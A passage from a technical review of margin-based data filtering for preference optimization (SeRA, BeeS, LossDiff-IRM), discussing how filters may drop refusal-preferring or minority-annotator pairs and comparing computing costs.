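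Margins also vary with the type of task. In the code dataset, the reward model often gave similar scores to programs that do the same thing, so a single cut-off for all tasks could remove many code pairs. Selecting prompts by preference variance has a similar effect on questions like "Are you an AI assistant?", which Guo and colleagues give as a low-variance prompt because nearly every response to it is acceptable. The training data should still include some of these questions, though the model may need few.

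Difficult tasks can suffer for the same reason. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to choose between eight ways of solving a problem, such as working backwards or checking a numerical case. Its margins are differences in a utility score, not implicit rewards. They were high on the mathematics dataset HARDMath2, where one strategy was clearly best, and lower on ProofNet, where several worked about equally well. To refine the reasoning itself, the method samples pairs across the range of margins, because the model learns finer details from close comparisons. A margin filter could also keep some lower-margin pairs by applying its retention rate separately to each type of task.

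SeRA's scores by subject show no clear sign of such losses. Claude graded three models' answers to Evol-Instruct's mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. SeRA scored higher than iterative DPO, which keeps every pair, in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were TinyLlama in mathematics, at 4.55 out of 10 against 4.74, and Mistral-7B in reasoning, at 8.19 against 8.98. But the whole benchmark has only 218 questions, and the pairs SeRA generated may have made up for some of those its filter removed.

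If most of the data rewards detailed, compliant answers, a scoring model may give a negative margin to a pair that correctly prefers a refusal, and the filter could then discard that pair. Deng and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF can't reveal this, because GPT-4 judges which response is "more helpful or harmless" and a single win rate combines the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. A separate test on harmful requests would show whether a filter had weakened refusals.

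A filter can also remove the views of a minority of annotators while deleting very little data. Suppose a minority group supplies 3,000 of 10,000 labels and disagrees with the majority on a fifth of the prompts. Those prompts have 1,400 majority labels and 600 minority ones. A scoring model that has learned the majority view ranks all 600 pairs the opposite way from the minority's labels. Deleting those labels removes 6% of the dataset but 20% of the group's labels, including every one that differs from the majority view.

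The papers on SeRA, BeeS and LossDiff-IRM don't report which kinds of prompt survive filtering or how many labels each annotator group loses. Their main experiments could not have measured losses by annotator group, because they used UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The closest evidence on coverage comes from UltraMix, a curated dataset whose developers had to add back pairs on topics that filtering had made too rare. They describe UltraMix as more diverse than TuluDPO, but that diversity depended on checking the mix of tasks, which a margin filter alone doesn't do.

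### Computing time

Ko and colleagues timed SeRA with TinyLlama on four A100 processors. Training took 3.27 hours. Scoring the original pairs added 0.56 hours, generating new responses added 0.38, and scoring those responses added 0.24. Together these steps added 1.18 hours, or 36% of the training time, while scoring the original pairs alone added 17%. Without generated pairs, two of the three epochs would each use 70% of the data, which should save about 0.65 hours and roughly offset the time spent scoring the original pairs.

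Each later iteration brings a smaller gain but takes similar resources. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, the win rate rose from 70.2% after the second iteration to 73.1% after the third, 74.5% after the fourth and 74.8% after the fifth.

Computing implicit rewards takes much less time than asking a language model for written judgments. For Mistral-7B's responses, it took 4.3 hours, while prompting the model to grade its own answers took 54.6 hours. Ko and colleagues also cite a cost of $34,000 for the GPT-4 annotations in Direct Nash Optimization. A small public reward model may be enough. When Guo and colleagues selected prompts with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the trained models did about as well as when the reward model had 8 billion parameters.

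Exact influence is the score that takes the most computation. Zhang and colleagues needed 10 hours to compute it for 5,000 pairs, with almost 4 hours spent on the validation gradients and 6 on the individual pairs. LossDiff-IRM took 5 minutes, which is about 120 times faster. Scoring their full training set of 48,908 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model took 2 hours and 14 minutes.

That comparison leaves out training. LossDiff-IRM trains for about one epoch on all the pairs, and trains an auxiliary model on 12,227 validation pairs, before the two final epochs on the selected data. If the auxiliary model also takes one epoch and the method keeps 64% of the pairs, total training is about 27% more than two epochs on all the pairs. The method would have to keep less than 38% of the pairs to save training time.

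BeeS saves more time because it keeps only a tenth of the data. Deng and colleagues took about 9 hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback with four A100s, so training on a tenth of it should take about 0.9 hours. Scoring every response with the reward model would take roughly 2.4 hours at the speed they report for their iterative experiments, and the small helper model adds some more. Selection therefore takes longer than training, but the total is probably still well below 9 hours.

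Selection saves less time in iterative training, because BeeS can discard new pairs only after the model has generated the responses and the reward model has scored them. Generation and scoring took about 3.5 hours per round for 20,000 prompts. Training on all the resulting pairs would add about 2.9 hours, and training on a quarter of them about 0.7. Selection therefore cuts the time per round by about a third, not counting the time needed to compute implicit margins.
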